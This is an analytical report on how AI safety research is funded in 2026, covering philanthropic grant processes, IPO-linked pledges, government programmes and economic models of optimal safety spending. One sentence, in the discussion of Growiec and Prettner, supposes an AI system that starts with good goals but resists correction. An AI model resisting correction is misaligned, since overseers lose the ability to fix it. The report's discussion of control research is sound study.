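The method therefore helps unusual projects that a committee would reject. However, an evaluator who expects others to support a popular project can understate its value and save money for personal favourites. In the example, B valued the first payment to the agent tests at 8 but didn't have to make it, because A had already done so.

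The Survival and Flourishing Fund runs several of these simulations and adds up the results. In 2024, a grant was the sum of what three groups of evaluators recommended, in tracks called Main, Freedom and Fairness, plus an allocation from an extra, artificial evaluator called the "Synthetic Mean Recommender" (*SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2024). In 2025, twelve people took part across the three tracks (*SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2025).

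The main round of 2026 was the largest so far, with $63.13 million recommended in 115 grants to 114 organisations. Tallinn is paying $34.10 million of this and Moskovitz the rest. Before the round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026) estimated $10 million to $20 million for the broad Main Track and $2 million to $4 million for the Freedom Track. The Main Track total was within its estimate, at $13.49 million, but the Freedom Track total was $31.22 million, almost half of the whole round. The 2024 round also exceeded its estimate, though by much less. These forecasts are therefore a weak guide for an organisation deciding whether to apply.

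The organisers have admitted that the round also had problems. Ethan Ashkie, who runs the company that administers the process, wrote in September that it had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators. Some applications that evaluators wanted to fund did not go forward. The company had asked a panel of nine outside organisations for opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants whose possible harms people were still debating. It later said the panel was only advisory and that earlier messages had wrongly described it as able to approve or veto grants. In October the fund withdrew one recommendation because of the recipient's public statements.

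These failures are connected to the method's appeal. If one supporter is enough to fund a project, the process needs another safeguard against projects that could do damage, such as advocacy that inflames public debate about AI. The organisers seem to have added that safeguard only after evaluators had done much of their work, and without settling who had the final say.

### Lightcone Commons

In July 2026, Oliver Habryka announced Lightcone Commons, an attempt to open a version of the S-process to any donor. His organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, had earlier helped build the software for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy*, Habryka argues that donors to non-profits each want to give last, because if somebody else pays for a project that everyone likes, they have more left for causes that nobody else supports.

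When two donors want to fund the same project, the platform splits the cost between them in proportion to how much each is giving in that round. If one donor is giving $10 million and the other $5 million, the first pays $200,000 of a $300,000 project and the second pays $100,000. Donors can see the applications and simulate where their money would go before they commit anything, and they can leave at any time. They pay a 5% fee on top of their grants, 3% to the platform and 2% to the evaluators they rely on.

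*Introducing Lightcone Commons*, an account by one of the evaluators, put the expected total for the first round at about $20 million. Manifund reports that by November 1 the platform expected to grant about $45 million. Lightcone has since decided the grants, and one recipient, the prediction market company Manifold Markets, says it will get $275,000. The evaluators' 2% of $45 million comes to about $900,000 for fifteen people. They have some reason to promote their own judgement because they earn more when donors rely on them more, though donors can check their past recommendations before trusting them.

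The new platform partly overlaps with the older fund. Tallinn and Moskovitz put money into both, and Nate Soares and Zvi Mowshowitz, who were Recommenders in 2025, are among Lightcone's first evaluators. An applicant these people dislike has therefore gained fewer new chances than the number of funds suggests. Still, an odd idea is more likely to have a supporter among fifteen evaluators with separate views than between one grantmaker and one approver.

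### The shortage of grantmakers

Coefficient Giving says it is now limited more by staff time than by money. This is plausible. Manifund estimates that the equivalent of 75 full-time staff work on Coefficient's AI grants, including a share of operations and communications. If they commit $1 billion in 2026, that is about $13 million per person. The OpenAI Foundation has named only three people who work on AI resilience, and a small team may be one reason it has been slow to publish its grants. Schmidt Sciences lost the director of its AI safety programme in July 2026, and by November it had missed its planned dates for announcing the results of two funding calls.

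In a forum comment from the Open Philanthropy years, the grantmaker Peter Favaloro wrote that a lack of grantmaking staff had held back technical AI safety funding. But he added that when the team looked for opportunities it had missed, it found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready for funding. This suggests there is also a shortage of people able to run good projects, which more grantmakers would relieve only if they spent their time helping to create such projects.

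Funders can also move money quickly with fewer staff than the claim implies. A $160 million grant does not take a thousand times as much work as one of $160,000, so a funder short of staff can give out more by making larger grants. Coefficient has done this, and most of the grants above $20 million it has ever made for catastrophic risks date from 2026. It has also handed its career grants to BlueDot, which now decides on its smallest grants in about five days. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributed its $63 million with twelve part-time Recommenders and a permanent staff of ten. This shows that a funder can distribute money without a large team, though it doesn't prove that the fund chose well, and the fund's troubles in 2026 suggest that it could have used more staff.

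Money is still scarce for small projects. Grantmaking.ai, an initiative housed at Manifund, gave away $1 million in 2026. It received 581 applications and reviewers endorsed 91, but the money covered only 33, so at least 58 endorsed projects got nothing from that round. Some may have found money elsewhere, and one reviewer's endorsement is a lower standard than Coefficient's. But more staff would not have helped these applicants, because reviewers had already endorsed their projects.

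Even Coefficient's own statements are mixed on whether a shortage of people is the main constraint. Berger writes in his letter that funding still falls well short of the opportunities across its causes. Coefficient said in September that it was hiring aggressively, but its careers page listed no open positions in mid-October. It may have just filled them, and it accepts general applications, but the page gave little sign that people were the main constraint. Berger also notes that grantmakers can earn millions of dollars a year at AI companies, so much of the shortage is probably of experienced people willing to accept a grantmaker's pay.

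A shortage of skilled grantmakers limits how fast the largest funders can start new organisations and judge technical work, and this will matter more if a great deal of new money arrives. The shortage is not the main obstacle for a small project that evaluators have approved, or for one in a field the large funders have decided not to enter.

### Money that depends on AI companies' shares

The new money, if it comes, will come largely from AI companies' shares. Anthropic went public on November 18, 2026, at $83 a share, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three kinds of charitable promise that depend on that stock. Anthropic has put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, which it owns. About half of its employees take part in a share-donation programme, and the company adds up to three shares for each one they pledge.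 The seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their holdings.

The promises from the company and its employees were worth about $156 billion at $95 a share, including about $23 billion pledged by employees and $53 billion in matching gifts from the company. At the November 23 price of $87.64, the total was about $144 billion. Each $1 change in the share price changes the total by roughly $1.6 billion, almost as much as all the funders in Manifund's count expect to give in 2026.

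The founders' pledge would add $112 billion at the listing price, but it is the least reliable part. Anthropic describes these pledges in its filing as revocable and not legally binding. The founders may have to wait up to a year to sell, and most employees cannot sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027. After that, the shares may go into donor-advised funds, charitable accounts that give the donor an immediate tax deduction but have no deadline for passing the money on. Little of this wealth can reach researchers before mid-2027.

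Nobody has said how much of the money that Anthropic and its employees have promised to charity will go to research on AI risks. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that charities for global poverty and animal welfare are also preparing for donations. The promises were worth $136 billion at the listing price. If a tenth of that went to AI risk research over ten years, the field would gain about $1.4 billion a year, adding about three-quarters to the total expected for 2026. If the share price fell by 80%, the same tenth would provide less than $300 million a year.

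A fall of that size is possible. AI shares were volatile in the autumn of 2026. Canelakes reports that Anthropic's fell 8.5% on their second day of trading, and according to Pollard, the sector's swings, including recent turmoil at Nvidia, have left sceptics doubting how much money there will be to give away. For *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked a few people in the field how likely frontier companies were to lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One cited an AI model's estimate of 10% and would have guessed higher. These are casual guesses, but a charity signing a five-year lease should take a 10% chance of such a fall seriously.

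A crash would also hurt existing funders. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is largely its stake in OpenAI, and Chen, who founded Manifund, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz also have a lot of money in AI. An organisation with four funders would therefore be less secure than it looks, because a crash could hit several of them at once. One person Chen asked wondered whether this would matter, since safety funding may be worth less if AI development slows down. That may be true of research on future systems, but people would still be using existing ones, and laboratories that had to dismiss their staff would take years to rebuild.

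It is also unclear whether this money can support independent research. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) argues that outside scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on how highly the market values those companies. Its main example is Redwood, which helped investigate OpenAI and relies on a funder that expects AI wealth to expand philanthropy by about $40 billion a year. This dependence is real but weaker than control, because a rise in Anthropic's share price may make a donor richer without giving Anthropic the power to stop a grant. The Public Benefit Fund is different because Anthropic owns it outright. Employees who give shares fall in between, because they may still hold stock that would lose value if a study they paid for found something alarming.

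Coefficient has tried to remove one such conflict. It sometimes invests in AI and biosecurity companies as well as making grants, and in October 2026 it announced that it and Good Ventures would by default give the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that buys mosquito nets, so that Coefficient has no financial interest in companies that its AI policy work might affect. Coefficient expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027. Moskovitz and Tuna, early investors in Anthropic, had already moved their stake to a non-profit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally, a spokesperson said.

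Under the policy, Coefficient does not gain when a company it has backed becomes more valuable. It still depends on the technology industry more broadly, because the couple's other wealth and that of the donors it advises can rise and fall with the industry. Astralis goes further in one respect by refusing money from major AI companies and their employees. It can do so while it has other donors, but the rule excludes it from what may soon be the largest source of money in the field.

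## What governments pay for

Governments fund risk research by employing researchers in their own institutes and by giving grants to people who work elsewhere. This funding depends on yearly budgets and on what ministers want the research for, but it does not rise and fall with AI companies' share prices.

A government institute can do some work that outsiders can't. The UK AI Security Institute has recruited over 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and gives them priority access to top models. They can test a model before its public release and report a dangerous result to ministers without publishing it. But the institute has no direct regulatory powers, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, so it depends on companies' cooperation. Its staff must also work on whatever the government considers urgent.

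Grants reach people who would not take a government job, such as an economics professor with a good idea about AI. The funder gets a wider range of ideas but has less control over the work once it begins, and most grantees have no special access to unreleased models. Adding grant spending to the budgets of government institutes can count money twice, because an institute may pay for grants out of its own budget.

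### The UK's Alignment Project

The Alignment Project began on July 30, 2025 with over £15 million, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. It offered grants and up to £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon.

The UK AI Security Institute received more than 800 funding applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It judged each one on relevance, feasibility, originality, whether anyone could act on the results, and the strength of the team. It invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals and helped them improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals, and 60 projects won funding.

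About one in 13 applicants succeeded, compared with six in ten of those shortlisted. Most of the selection therefore happened at the first stage, before applicants had worked out their plans in detail with the institute's staff. This saves everyone time but disadvantages unfamiliar ideas that take a long proposal to explain.

The winners include people from well outside computer science. Dirk Bergemann at Yale, Stephen Morris at MIT and their colleagues are applying the economics of incentives and information to AI systems. One of their questions is what an AI system should remember. A developer can build an AI system that forgets a conversation, which an employer can't make a worker do, and this may allow forms of control that have no equivalent among people.

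Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are working on the algorithm that adjusts a model during training. Today's algorithms produce strong models, but it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions they will reach. The new method follows a known probability distribution, which could help developers steer training away from misaligned solutions. The team will also test whether a related change makes training faster and improves performance, in which case money meant for alignment will also have made AI more capable.

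The £27 million total averages about £450,000 per project, though the average cash grant may be lower if the total includes computing credits. New partners added £12 million between the launch and the awards. The institute names 16 backers, including itself, but its award announcement gives a separate figure only for OpenAI, £5.6 million. The other £21.4 million combines contributions from companies, charities and the British, Canadian and Australian governments, so the cost to British taxpayers is unclear.

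Some people both advise the fund and receive its money. Yoshua Bengio was on the advisory board at the launch, and LawZero, which he founded, won a grant. The board also included a Google DeepMind scientist and the head of Redwood Research. Such overlaps are hard to avoid in a small field, and they are a reason for a fund to publish how it handles conflicts of interest.

When the institute announced the awards, it said that applications for the next round would open in summer 2026. It later said, without giving a reason, that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. More than 700 unsuccessful applicants therefore lost a chance to try again that year.

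Geoffrey Irving was the institute's chief scientist when the Alignment Project began. He now leads Resolution, which has a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, more than four times the project's total.

### Other British funding

Transformer reports that the UK institute has almost six times the funding of its American counterpart and more than three times the staff. If that comparison is based on the American centre's maximum of $10 million for fiscal 2026, the UK institute gets a little under $60 million a year. Not all of this is research spending, because the institute also advises other parts of government.

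The UK AI Security Institute's Systemic Safety grants support research on the settings where people use AI. The 20 grants are worth up to £200,000 each, so they cost £4 million at most. With one of them, the Alan Turing Institute is studying how AI-generated disinformation could contribute to public disorder after a security incident. Other grants fund work on accidents in high-hazard industries, the privacy risks of wearable devices, and ways to investigate AI incidents and learn from them. In 2025 the AI Security Institute opened a separate Challenge Fund, which offered another £5 million in grants of up to £200,000 each for research on safeguards, control and related problems.

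The largest British programme is Safeguarded AI, funded by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the government set up to support ambitious and risky research. ARIA has backed the programme with £59 million, according to the agency's *Funded projects*. The programme is developing a mathematical language in which people, and later AI systems, can describe part of the world, state what must not happen, and prove that a controller meets that requirement.

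For a power grid, the description might cover how electricity flows between stations, and the requirement might be that no line ever overloads. An AI system would design a controller and attach a proof certificate, an argument that a computer can check efficiently, so nobody would have to trust the AI system. The guarantee would still be only as good as the description of the grid, and describing a hospital or a labour market this precisely would be much harder.

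Several of the theory projects have closed, but the programme is still accepting applications on cybersecurity. ARIA now aims to use fleets of AI agents to model and check critical computer systems and the physical equipment they control. This research covers both the safety of AI and its use to make other systems safe.

These four programmes total at most £95 million (about $125 million) over several years, including the company and charity money in the Alignment Project. That is less than Resolution's grant. The total excludes the institute's own research and Nvidia's computing pledge, which is not public money.

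### The UK institute's new name and remit

In February 2025, the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would focus on risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech.

Alignment remained part of the institute's work after the change. At the launch of the Alignment Project, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that making AI behave as people want was central to the institute's work of protecting national security. This idea of security included the danger of AI systems that nobody can control, even when no enemy is involved.

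The effect on social research is harder to judge. The institute launched the Systemic Safety programme before the change but announced the winners under its new name. They included projects on workers' skills, privacy and local government. The much larger programme that followed was about alignment. Two programmes are too few to prove that the new remit caused the shift, but researchers who study discrimination by AI systems now have good reason to look for funding elsewhere.

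### AI Forge in the United States

AI Forge funds universities to work on AI problems that matter for national security. It was developed by DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US funder of basic research outside medicine. They work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

The government settled the topics before it approached most universities. In January 2026, eight frontier AI companies met chief AI officers from more than fifteen military and intelligence bodies and agreed on the most important problems. DARPA turned the results into 15 research challenges. On June 1 it asked universities what they could contribute and gave them three weeks to reply. It received nearly 130 responses.

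A forum of universities, companies and government agencies is meant to fund and guide the projects, with a non-profit, Riverside Research, handling the administration. GovSignals' *About AI Forge* describes how a team gets money:

1. Riverside Research sends the forum's members a call for proposals.
2. Each university may submit one abstract of up to five pages, on one challenge.
3. The forum's governing council invites some of the teams to present their ideas at a Pitch Day.
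4. The council chooses the winners, and Riverside Research negotiates a subcontract with each university.
5. The team works for 12 months and then demonstrates its results to the council.

DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026) outlined plans for several awards a year, each worth $750,000 to $3 million or more. The first cycle capped each project at $1.5 million, including salaries and overheads but not computing, which the programme supplies separately. Further calls should follow about every six months, and DARPA plans to revise the challenges equally often.

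A one-year award suits a team that already has its staff better than a new laboratory, which might spend half the year hiring, or a doctoral student who needs funding for much longer. Only US citizens and permanent residents can lead a project, and all other foreign participants need government approval before Pitch Day. But winners should release their work under permissive open-source licences, so other researchers and companies can use it for free.

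The AI Forge website, run by GovSignals, lists 129 participating institutions and no active projects. It also lists no open challenges, although DARPA has published 15, so its counters may be out of date. The site shows no award announcements, and it is too early to compare AI Forge's results with the Alignment Project's.

Companies have more influence over AI Forge than they would over a purely public programme. They helped choose the topics, they are to provide models and computing, and their representatives may review what universities submit. DARPA tells companies that joining will help them gain credibility in national security and shape how the government verifies future AI systems. The university teams therefore won't be fully independent of the companies whose models they study.

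### What a national security purpose includes

The 15 challenges fall into three areas.

| Area | Challenges |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | Predict a model's behaviour from its internal causes; trace a failure back through a long series of steps; automate explanations; follow an agent's plans and use of tools; evaluate AI that does science better than experts |
| Control | Build models that know when to ask for help; record where each component came from; confine agents securely; correct agents while they are running; design tests that predict performance in real use |
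| Adversarial robustness | Withstand corrupted training data; resist attackers who adapt; protect a group of agents when an enemy takes over some of them; secure models that keep learning; measure robustness in a way officials can rely on |

DARPA argues that these problems are underfunded because solving them brings no immediate commercial payoff. This is convincing for some of them, such as building an agent that can move between levels of classified information without leaking any, which few customers need. It is less convincing for control in general, because a company that sells agents to banks also needs to confine those agents, and OpenAI has started paying for expensive monitoring of its own. NSF hopes that companies and federal agencies will adopt the results, and they are most likely to do so where civilian and military needs overlap.

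The list includes control and multi-agent safety, the two topics on which Delaney and colleagues found no company papers. But its multi-agent challenge is about an adversary who takes over some of the agents or feeds them false information, so a study of collusion between pricing agents, with no adversary, would not fit.

The military purpose also means that some questions are decided before the research starts. DARPA's challenge on models that keep learning after release is based on the position that their benefits in the field outweigh the risks, and it covers only how to secure them. A researcher who suspected that armed forces should not use such models would have to look for funding elsewhere. Research that makes a military AI system more reliable may prevent accidents, but it may also make commanders more willing to use the system.

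None of the challenges covers jobs, discrimination, pollution or the welfare of AI systems. None covers how much a chatbot would help a novice make a biological weapon either, though that is plainly a national security question. Other programmes may cover that question, but AI Forge shows that even a security topic can be left out if it does not fit the form of the call.

Civilian agencies could fill some of these gaps. In June 2026 the House science committee approved a bill that would direct NIST to improve measurement of data centres' energy and water use, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Representative Luz Rivas wanted to amend the bill to add research on how this use affects nearby communities, but dropped the amendment and said the majority had threatened to withdraw the whole bill.

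### The budget of the US AI centre

Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion for fiscal 2026, which ended on September 30. According to Federal Budget IQ, lawmakers instructed NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement, and up to $10 million to expand this work through the AI centre. The $10 million is a maximum, so the centre might have received less. In an April 2026 coalition letter, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) counts the $10 million as part of the $55 million.

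Congress was still negotiating the 2027 figure in early December, after the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released five funding bills on November 12. A temporary law keeps agencies running until December 11, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. Such laws usually continue spending at about the previous year's rate, so $10 million is the best guide to the centre's present funding.

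The centre could get a larger budget. The House science committee unanimously approved a bill that would authorise $20 million a year for it from 2027 to 2032, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called $20 million insufficient and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the centre would need. The committee's chairman also favoured an increase, Roll Call reports.

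Only part of the centre's money goes to risk research. It was the US AI Safety Institute until 2025, when the commerce secretary announced plans to make it "pro-innovation" and "pro-science", in the words of the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. A presentation by NIST (2026) gives the centre five tasks:

- help AI spread through the US economy
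- encourage other countries to adopt American AI
- track competition with China
- support the secure deployment of American AI
- protect American AI from adversaries

The last two clearly involve risk research, while the first two are closer to trade promotion. Tracking competition with China can still produce useful safety findings. The centre has tested Chinese models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and published research on serious security vulnerabilities. But a centre that looks for flaws mainly in foreign models would neglect most of the strongest models, which are American.

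The centre's position within the government has also been unsteady. A June letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the White House had reined in the centre as national security concerns grew.

OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the UK institute found and none that the US centre found, according to Transformer. This comparison probably understates the US centre's work, since some of its findings may be secret. Still, the US government spends about a sixth as much as Britain's, so it should expect to find less.

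### Canada, the EU and China

Canada set up its AI Safety Institute in 2024 with C$50 million over five years. The institute's grants programme is run by the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a research organisation with public and private funding. In February 2026, CIFAR committed C$1 million to the Alignment Project (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). The money supports four Canadian projects at C$165,000 each for one year, with a possible second year.

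The first year costs C$660,000. If the whole C$1 million goes to grants, the rest would extend two of the four projects. One of them, led by Bei Jiang at the University of Alberta, is about failures too rare for ordinary testing to reveal. A model that gives dangerous advice once in ten million conversations would probably pass any normal test, but could still do so every day if enough people used it. Jiang is adapting statistical tools from other fields that deal with rare events.

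Brooks writes that these projects bring CIFAR's programme for the institute to 16 projects. Britain also includes them in its count of Alignment Project grants, so adding the two countries' programmes together would count them twice.

The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act for general-purpose models, funds work on AI risks through contracts. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with assessing the most serious risks from these models. Contracts give a regulator the tests it needs but leave researchers little room to follow up unexpected results. The EU's main research programme, Horizon Europe, also supports work on trustworthy AI. It has no single budget line for risk research, so calculating a total would require reading and classifying the individual grants.

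China's spending is even harder to estimate. Its counterpart to the British and American institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of existing universities and laboratories with no publicly known budget of its own. Those institutions presumably pay for their safety research out of general research money. The lack of a figure is not evidence that spending is either low or high.

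### Risk research inside larger AI budgets

NSF invests over $700 million a year in AI, according to NSF's *Super Intelligence*. The money pays for basic research, the use of AI in other sciences and studies of AI's economic and social effects, but NSF does not say how much goes to risk research. By comparison, five to ten AI Forge projects a year at the first cycle's maximum would cost $7.5 million to $15 million, or about 1% to 2% of NSF's AI spending. DARPA and other agencies may be paying for much of AI Forge, so its share of NSF's own money could be even smaller.

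NSF also funds other risk research. In the survey of machine learning conferences described earlier, 8.3% of papers in 2026 were about AI safety. The same share of NSF's AI funding would be about $58 million a year, several times the cost of AI Forge. NSF's actual spending on safety could be much lower, since many of its AI grants pay for using AI in fields such as chemistry. It could also be higher if safety is defined more broadly to include research on fairness and work.

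| Programme | Amount | What the figure covers | How much is risk research |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Alignment Project | £27M | First round, with company and charity money | All |
| UK Systemic Safety grants | Up to £4M | 20 grants at the maximum size | All |
| UK Safeguarded AI | £59M | The whole programme, over several years | Most |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50M | Commitment over five years | Most |
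| AI Forge | $7.5M to $15M a year | Estimate from award sizes, without computing | Most |
| US AI centre | Up to $10M | Fiscal 2026 | Part |
| NIST's AI research and measurement | At least $55M | Fiscal 2026, probably including the centre | Unknown |
| NSF's AI investment | Over $700M a year | All AI research and training | Unknown |

Headlines about government spending on AI are usually about the kind of money in the last row. In July 2026, for example, the US government pledged $5 billion to increase the use of AI in scientific research (Kovac 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). None of it belongs in a total for risk research unless an agency sets aside part of it for that purpose. The National AI Research Resource, a pilot that gives American researchers and students access to computing and data, supports safety research along with other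 work, so the share of its cost that counts as risk research depends on who uses it.

Counting individual grants is also becoming harder. An executive order of September 29, 2026 directed agencies to use the term "super intelligence", and NSF is changing its communications to match. Searching its grants for "artificial intelligence" alone may soon miss some of them, making it look as if spending has fallen when it hasn't.

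Actual cuts are also possible. The House bill for 2027 would give NSF $7.0 billion, about 20% less than its current budget, and the president asked for a cut of nearly 55%, according to COSSA's *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026). COSSA, which lobbies for social science, adds that the president's budget would close NSF's directorate for social, behavioural and economic sciences. The House bill neither supports nor rejects this. Closing the directorate would have little effect on AI Forge's technical topics, but research on how AI changes work and institutions would lose one of its most natural sources of public money.

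## How much spending would be enough

These budgets don't show whether the world spends enough on AI risk. To judge that, economists put a money value on reducing the risk of death, then estimate how much each dollar would reduce that risk. They have standard figures for the value, but their estimates of the reduction are mostly guesses.

US agencies value a life at around $10 million when they set safety rules. The figure is based on what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to escape a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

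*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies this value to the risk that advanced AI kills everyone. Removing a 1% chance of death is worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000, to each person. That is more than a year's gross domestic product (GDP) per person in the United States, about $85,000. Spread over 20 years, it comes to $5,000 a year, and Jones concludes that spending about 5% of GDP each year could be worthwhile. This assumes that the spending removes the whole risk. Removing a tenth of the risk would be worth a tenth as much.

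Jones compares the risk from AI with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Americans responded by cutting economic activity by nearly 4% of GDP. People will evidently give up a lot to avoid a risk of this size. But staying at home was a fairly dependable way to avoid a virus, and nobody knows of anything as dependable for AI. Jones also accepts that the pandemic was short and that 4% may not have been the right amount.

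### Jones's model

In Jones's model, a typical person divides income y between consumption c and safety spending x. AI may kill everyone at the end of a period, which lasts ten years in the baseline. If it doesn't, the danger is over. The person chooses x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V, where c + x = y.

Here u(c) is the satisfaction that consumption brings during the period, δ(x) is the probability of extinction, V is the value of life afterwards, and β discounts the future. Safety spending makes people poorer now and more likely to survive. The link between spending and risk is

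δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx).

δ₀ is the risk with no spending, and φ is the share of it that spending could ever remove. The effectiveness of spending, α, determines how fast the removable part shrinks. Jones sets α by asking how much of the removable risk would disappear if society spent a year's GDP on the problem. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1%, half of that is removable, and spending a year's GDP removes half of the removable part. The first year's GDP would therefore cut the risk from 1% to 0.75%, and the second would cut it to 0.625%.

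At the best level of spending,

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V.

The left side is the satisfaction people lose when they consume one dollar less, and the right side is the value of the safety the dollar buys. When safety spending is below the optimum, another dollar does more good as safety spending than as consumption.

Jones also rearranges this condition into a quick estimate. The ratio of safety spending to consumption equals the product of three numbers: the percentage fall in risk from 1% more spending, the risk itself, and the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. With values of 0.01, 1% and 180, safety spending comes to 1.8% of consumption.

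Solving the full model gives a much larger figure, 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. Jones's published results change as follows when one assumption changes.

| Change from the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP per year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| The risk without spending is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| The risk without spending is 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Spending can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
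| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| People also value one future generation | 29.5% | 0.56% |

The last row triples the value of survival by adding as many future people as there are people alive now, each with twice as much life ahead as a 40-year-old.

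The two rows on effectiveness show that more effective research doesn't always justify more spending. If spending a year's GDP would remove only 20% of the removable risk, people should spend less than in the baseline because each dollar achieves so little. If it would remove 80%, they should also spend less, because a smaller sum would remove most of that risk.

Jones then ran the model 10 million times with random values for the uncertain assumptions. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in a third of the runs and at least 1% of GDP, a very large budget, in 65%. Only about 2% of runs gave a small positive budget.

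### A check in dollars

The 15.8% result is inconsistent with the value Jones places on a life. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years' GDP, or about $134,000 per person. It lowers the risk by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth $33,000 per person at $10 million per life.

The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. The model measures spending against ten years of income but the value of life against one year's, so life counts for ten times too much relative to the spending. With both on the same scale, the best level of spending in the baseline is zero. Even the first dollars, which buy the most safety, are not worth their cost:

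1. At the start, spending removes risk at a rate of about 0.35 percentage points per year's GDP.
2. At $10 million per life, 0.35 points is worth about $35,000 per person.
3. A year's GDP costs $85,000 per person, so each dollar buys about 41 cents' worth of safety.

If the risk is 5% instead of 1%, each early dollar buys five times as much safety, worth about $2, and the corrected optimum is 8.3% of GDP. At a risk of 10%, it is 15.8%. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of the risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Jones's case for very large spending holds for people who accept those estimates. It also holds, more weakly, for people who think the risk is 1% but count one future generation, since their corrected optimum is about 2.7%.

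The quick estimate needs the same correction. Spread over ten years, 1.8% of one year's income is 0.18% a year, or roughly $50 billion a year in the United States.

### What people would pay for certainty

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how much risk a society should accept in return for faster growth, and how much it should pay to avoid that risk. "P(doom)" informally means the probability that AI kills humanity or permanently takes away its power. Unlike Jones, they allow for a danger that appears late, for instance if an AI system starts with good goals but resists correction when circumstances change.

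Estimates of how much extinction risk society should accept in exchange for faster growth depend heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. In one analysis's preferred case, it loses value so fast that even unlimited wealth adds only a limited amount to wellbeing. If AI would raise growth to 30% a year, society should then accept at most a 0.28% chance of immediate extinction. If extra consumption loses value somewhat more slowly, so that wellbeing can rise without limit, the acceptable chance is 45%.

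The 0.28% figure also depends on how much more people consume than they need to survive. It fits an assumption that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum, which leaves them little to gain from growth. If they consume only 47 times the minimum, for example $47,000 a year against $1,000, the same formula gives about 9%.

Growiec and Prettner calculate how much safety is worth to society, but only for the case where wellbeing can rise without limit. In that case, society would give up 87.5% of its consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. It would give up at least 10% even to remove two separate risks of 1% each. They conclude that current underinvestment in AI safety is colossal.

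That conclusion goes further than the calculation supports. These sums are the most that people would pay for a guarantee of safety, and the model has no function linking spending to risk. A patient might give up almost everything for a certain cure, but that doesn't show whether a particular clinical trial deserves money. The probabilities are also very uncertain. Growiec and Prettner list estimates of the probability of doom from below 0.01% to above 95%, and in Jones's model that range implies spending anywhere from nothing to most of the economy.

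### Why competing companies spend too little

Competition would keep company spending below the right level even if everyone agreed what that level was. Suppose two AI companies are each worth $100 billion, and a catastrophe at either one would destroy both. Each can spend money on safety research, with diminishing returns.

| One company's spending | Fall in the chance of catastrophe | Gain to that company | Gain to both companies |
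|---|---|---|---|
| First $1 billion | 1.6 points | $1.6 billion | $3.2 billion |
| Second $1 billion | 1.2 points | $1.2 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Third $1 billion | 0.7 points | $0.7 billion | $1.4 billion |
| Fourth $1 billion | 0.4 points | $0.4 billion | $0.8 billion |

A company that counts only its own gain stops at $2 billion, because a third billion would bring it only $0.7 billion. But each company's third billion would bring the two companies a combined $1.4 billion, so both would be richer if they agreed to spend $3 billion each.

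A race makes the shortfall worse. Suppose each $1 billion a company moves from product development to safety also lowers its chance of winning a $25 billion market by 2 percentage points, an expected loss of $0.5 billion. The second billion then costs the company $1.5 billion and brings in $1.2 billion, so each company stops at $1 billion. Together, the two companies would still choose $3 billion each, because one of them will win the market anyway. The public would want them to spend more, since a catastrophe would also harm people who own neither company.

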